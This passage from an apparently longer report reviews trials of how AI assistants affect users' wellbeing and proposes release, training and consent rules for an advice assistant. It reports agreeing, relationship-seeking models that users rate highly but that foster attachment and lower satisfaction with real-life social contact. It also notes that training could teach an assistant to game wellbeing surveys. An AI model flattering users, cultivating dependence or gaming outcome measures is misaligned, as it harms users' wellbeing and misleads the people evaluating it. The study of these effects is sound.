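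In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, people with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap widened. At the end, they also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship, again by about 6 points.

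For 23 per cent of participants, this sadness grew even as they came to like the model less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person develops the pattern. It isn't a clinical diagnosis, and they tested only for an increase.

None of this made people measurably healthier or happier. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and social health differed by 0.04 (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent only with small effects.

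The evidence on whether a month of use is better than a single conversation is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. People who talked about personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as those who had one conversation. People who talked about politics did somewhat better, so chatting with AI may sometimes help.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that preferences collected in single conversations systematically overestimate long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. People liked models most, and became most attached to them, when the models were moderately relationship-seeking, only slightly more so than the typical model released in 2025. A company that tunes this behaviour by first impressions could therefore end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

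### Three weeks of agreement

The trial closest to the advice assistant's situation is one of five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either had 12 sessions with one of three versions of GPT-4o or used no AI. One version agreed with people, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The topics included relationships and everyday habits. The researchers chose situations in which people had done or were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

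After each session, people rated the agreeing version as more helpful and more understanding than the others. But over the three weeks, its users reported less satisfaction with their real-life social contact than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

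The drop in satisfaction is small, 0.2 standard deviations, and comes from a measure the researchers had preregistered as exploratory. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI differed significantly between the agreeing and neutral versions. The other three were whether people felt understood by others, how humble they were about their own views, and how favourably they rated themselves. The versions didn't differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing either, so the trial is better evidence of a change in what people expect from one another than of a general decline in wellbeing.

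In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeing one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This weakens the case for letting users choose a coach, as an opt-in wellbeing mode would.

### An assistant that knows the user

Giving an assistant memory of its users might make its advice more useful, or make users more attached to it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people talk to an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For one group, the assistant had no information about the person. For another, it had summaries of their previous sessions, and for a third, it had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire.

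People in all three groups came to see the assistant as closer, more competent and more useful, and personalisation made no detectable difference to this. They also became more willing to act on its advice. After five days, people whose assistant had no information about them or only memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose assistant had the questionnaire summary didn't show this drop for friends and experts.

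Everyone in the trial used AI, so the trial can't show that AI caused the drop. The researchers also designed it to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation. Luettgau and colleagues did find a small benefit from personalisation two to three weeks after participants' single conversation. People whose chatbot had personal information about them scored 0.05 higher on the combined wellbeing measure than people whose chatbot didn't, but no higher than people who had talked about hobbies.

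### Two trials that found benefits

Flourish is a wellbeing app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks students how they feel and then suggests an activity, such as complimenting someone or writing down three good things. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at two US universities and a community college to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive mood than those on the waiting list, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness also fell faster, their sense of belonging grew, and they did not have the slight decline in flourishing seen in the control group.

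Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change detectably. Most of the benefits were small, and the main tests gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, which wouldn't pass a strict correction for the dozen or so outcomes the researchers tested. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication.

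The other positive result concerns Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group.

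Several differences could explain why these two trials found benefits when the others mostly didn't. The apps had content designed to change users' behavior, whereas the other trials mostly used general models with added instructions. Therabot's users also began with symptoms, so they had more room to improve than the general population. Both trials compared the app with a waiting list, and it is easier to show a benefit over a waiting list than over a pleasant conversation about hobbies.

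Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning people from one population to a purpose-built app, a general assistant used for personal problems, the same assistant used for hobbies, or a waiting list. If the app beat the waiting list by 0.3 standard deviations but beat the hobby conversations by only 0.05, little of its benefit would come from its psychological content.

### Quick and later measures in the same trial

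| Trial and comparison | Quick measure | Later measure |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal advice or hobbies | Wellbeing lower by 0.09 immediately after the conversation | No detectable difference after two to three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | 11 points more engaging in the first conversation | 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, and no detectable difference in emotional or social health |
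| Ibrahim and colleagues: agreeing or neutral | More helpful and understanding after each session | Satisfaction with real-life social contact lower by 0.19 points out of 7 over three weeks |
| Cachia and colleagues: Flourish or waiting list | Positive mood higher by 0.23 standard deviations at week four | Positive mood higher by 0.33 standard deviations at week six |

The quick measures err in different directions. First impressions of the warm and agreeing models were too favourable, but personal advice looked worse in a survey immediately after the conversation than it did later. The gain from Flourish may have grown between weeks four and six, though the difference is small enough to be chance. To correct its early ratings, a company therefore has to learn which kinds of behaviour each measure overrates or underrates, rather than subtract a fixed amount.

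### Release conditions

Before the trial, the company should write down what result would allow a release. With 1,570 answers per group, the 95 per cent interval around a difference in WHO-5 scores extends about 1.4 points either way.

| Condition | Rule for the advice assistant |
|---|---|
| A version meant to improve wellbeing | The intervals for the WHO-5 and for the share of settled questions both lie above zero |
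| A routine update | The interval for the WHO-5 lies above −2 points |
| Limits on harm | The interval for each harm rules out a rise of 3 percentage points |
| Users at higher risk | A separate sample shows no clear rise in any harm |
| Missing answers | No more than 30 per cent are missing, and a plausible difference among the missing users wouldn't reverse the result |

If a routine update lowers the average by 0.5 points, the interval runs from −1.9 to 0.9, and the update passes. If it lowers the average by 1 point, the interval runs from −2.4 to 0.4, and the update fails, even though the loss might be due to chance. Under this rule, the company must show that an update is safe enough, so an update can't pass just because the trial had too few people and no clear loss was detected.

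Twelve weeks is a long time for a company that updates its models every month or two. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. If a rule required a full trial for every small update, companies would either stop updating their models or soon ignore the rule.

The company could run full trials only for updates that change the reward, add memory or voice, or make the assistant behave clearly differently from the versions it has tested. For smaller updates, it could rely on the proxy and the behaviour checks. But small changes can add up, so once or twice a year it should also compare the current version with the last one that passed a full trial.

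### Returning the results to training

Every trial also tests the proxy again. Suppose the counsellors' rubric predicted that a new version would raise WHO-5 scores by 2 points, but the trial shows a fall of 0.5. The interval from −1.9 to 0.9 excludes the prediction, so the company should stop using the rubric as a reward until it finds out what went wrong. If the trial had shown a gain of 1 point, the interval would have included the predicted 2, and the company could have kept the rubric and waited for more evidence.

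The company can also retrain its value model on the outcomes, but then they no longer provide an independent check, so it should keep some users' answers out of training entirely. The surveys should come from outside the chat, and the assistant shouldn't know who is taking part. Otherwise, training could teach it to prepare people for the questions.

Some developers already use later outcomes in training, though not measurements of wellbeing. Pinterest trains its ranking system on activity that follows a recommendation, and OpenAI promised after the sycophancy episode to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Flourish collects mood and wellbeing data and uses feedback on conversations to adjust Sunnie's style for each person. But according to Cachia and colleagues, it never uses people's data to train the underlying language models. This protects privacy, but it also means that data on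 one user's outcomes doesn't improve the model for others.

### Consent and privacy

The trials show that paid volunteers will answer follow-up surveys, even though most users ignore surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants a median of $12 an hour. At that rate, four ten-minute surveys cost $8 per person, or about $36,000 for a trial that recruits 2,240 people for each of two versions. Finding people who keep bringing the same problem to an assistant would cost more than using a general research panel, but the wait for results is a bigger obstacle than the money.

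The objection that follow-up is intrusive is harder to dismiss. A company that asks about depression, loneliness and relationships is collecting some of people's most sensitive information. The minimal, opt-in collection that Anderson and colleagues propose would reduce the problem. For the advice assistant, the company would record only a study number, the version a person used, their survey answers and whether they stopped responding. It could compare two versions without keeping names with these records or reading anyone's conversations.

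Training a value model also requires the users' conversations. The company should ask separately for permission to use them, and people who refuse should still be able to take part in the trial. Conversations about relationships contain details about partners, friends and relatives who never agreed to share them. The company should remove names and other identifying details before anyone reads the transcripts, and delete the transcripts on a fixed date.

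Collecting less data makes results harder to check. To protect privacy, Cachia and colleagues didn't collect usage records from the app and instead asked students to copy their totals into the survey. The reported average was 3.5 days of use a week, but the averages for each two-week period work out to only about 2.6 days a week. A simple count of active days, without any conversation text, would have shown which figure was right while revealing little about anyone.

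People should be able to leave a study without losing access to the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants afterwards which version they had used and let them ask for their data, including their messages, to be deleted. The company should do the same. Its consent form also has to explain when the company will identify a respondent whose survey answer suggests that somebody is in danger.

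Relying on people who opt in also limits how widely the results apply. If the company assigns versions after people agree to take part, the comparison is fair for them, but users who refuse may be more private, more distressed or less attached to the product. The company can compare how often volunteers and refusers use the assistant without asking anyone about their wellbeing. If 60 per cent of volunteers use it every day, compared with 15 per cent of all users, the company should recruit more occasional users before applying the results to everyone.
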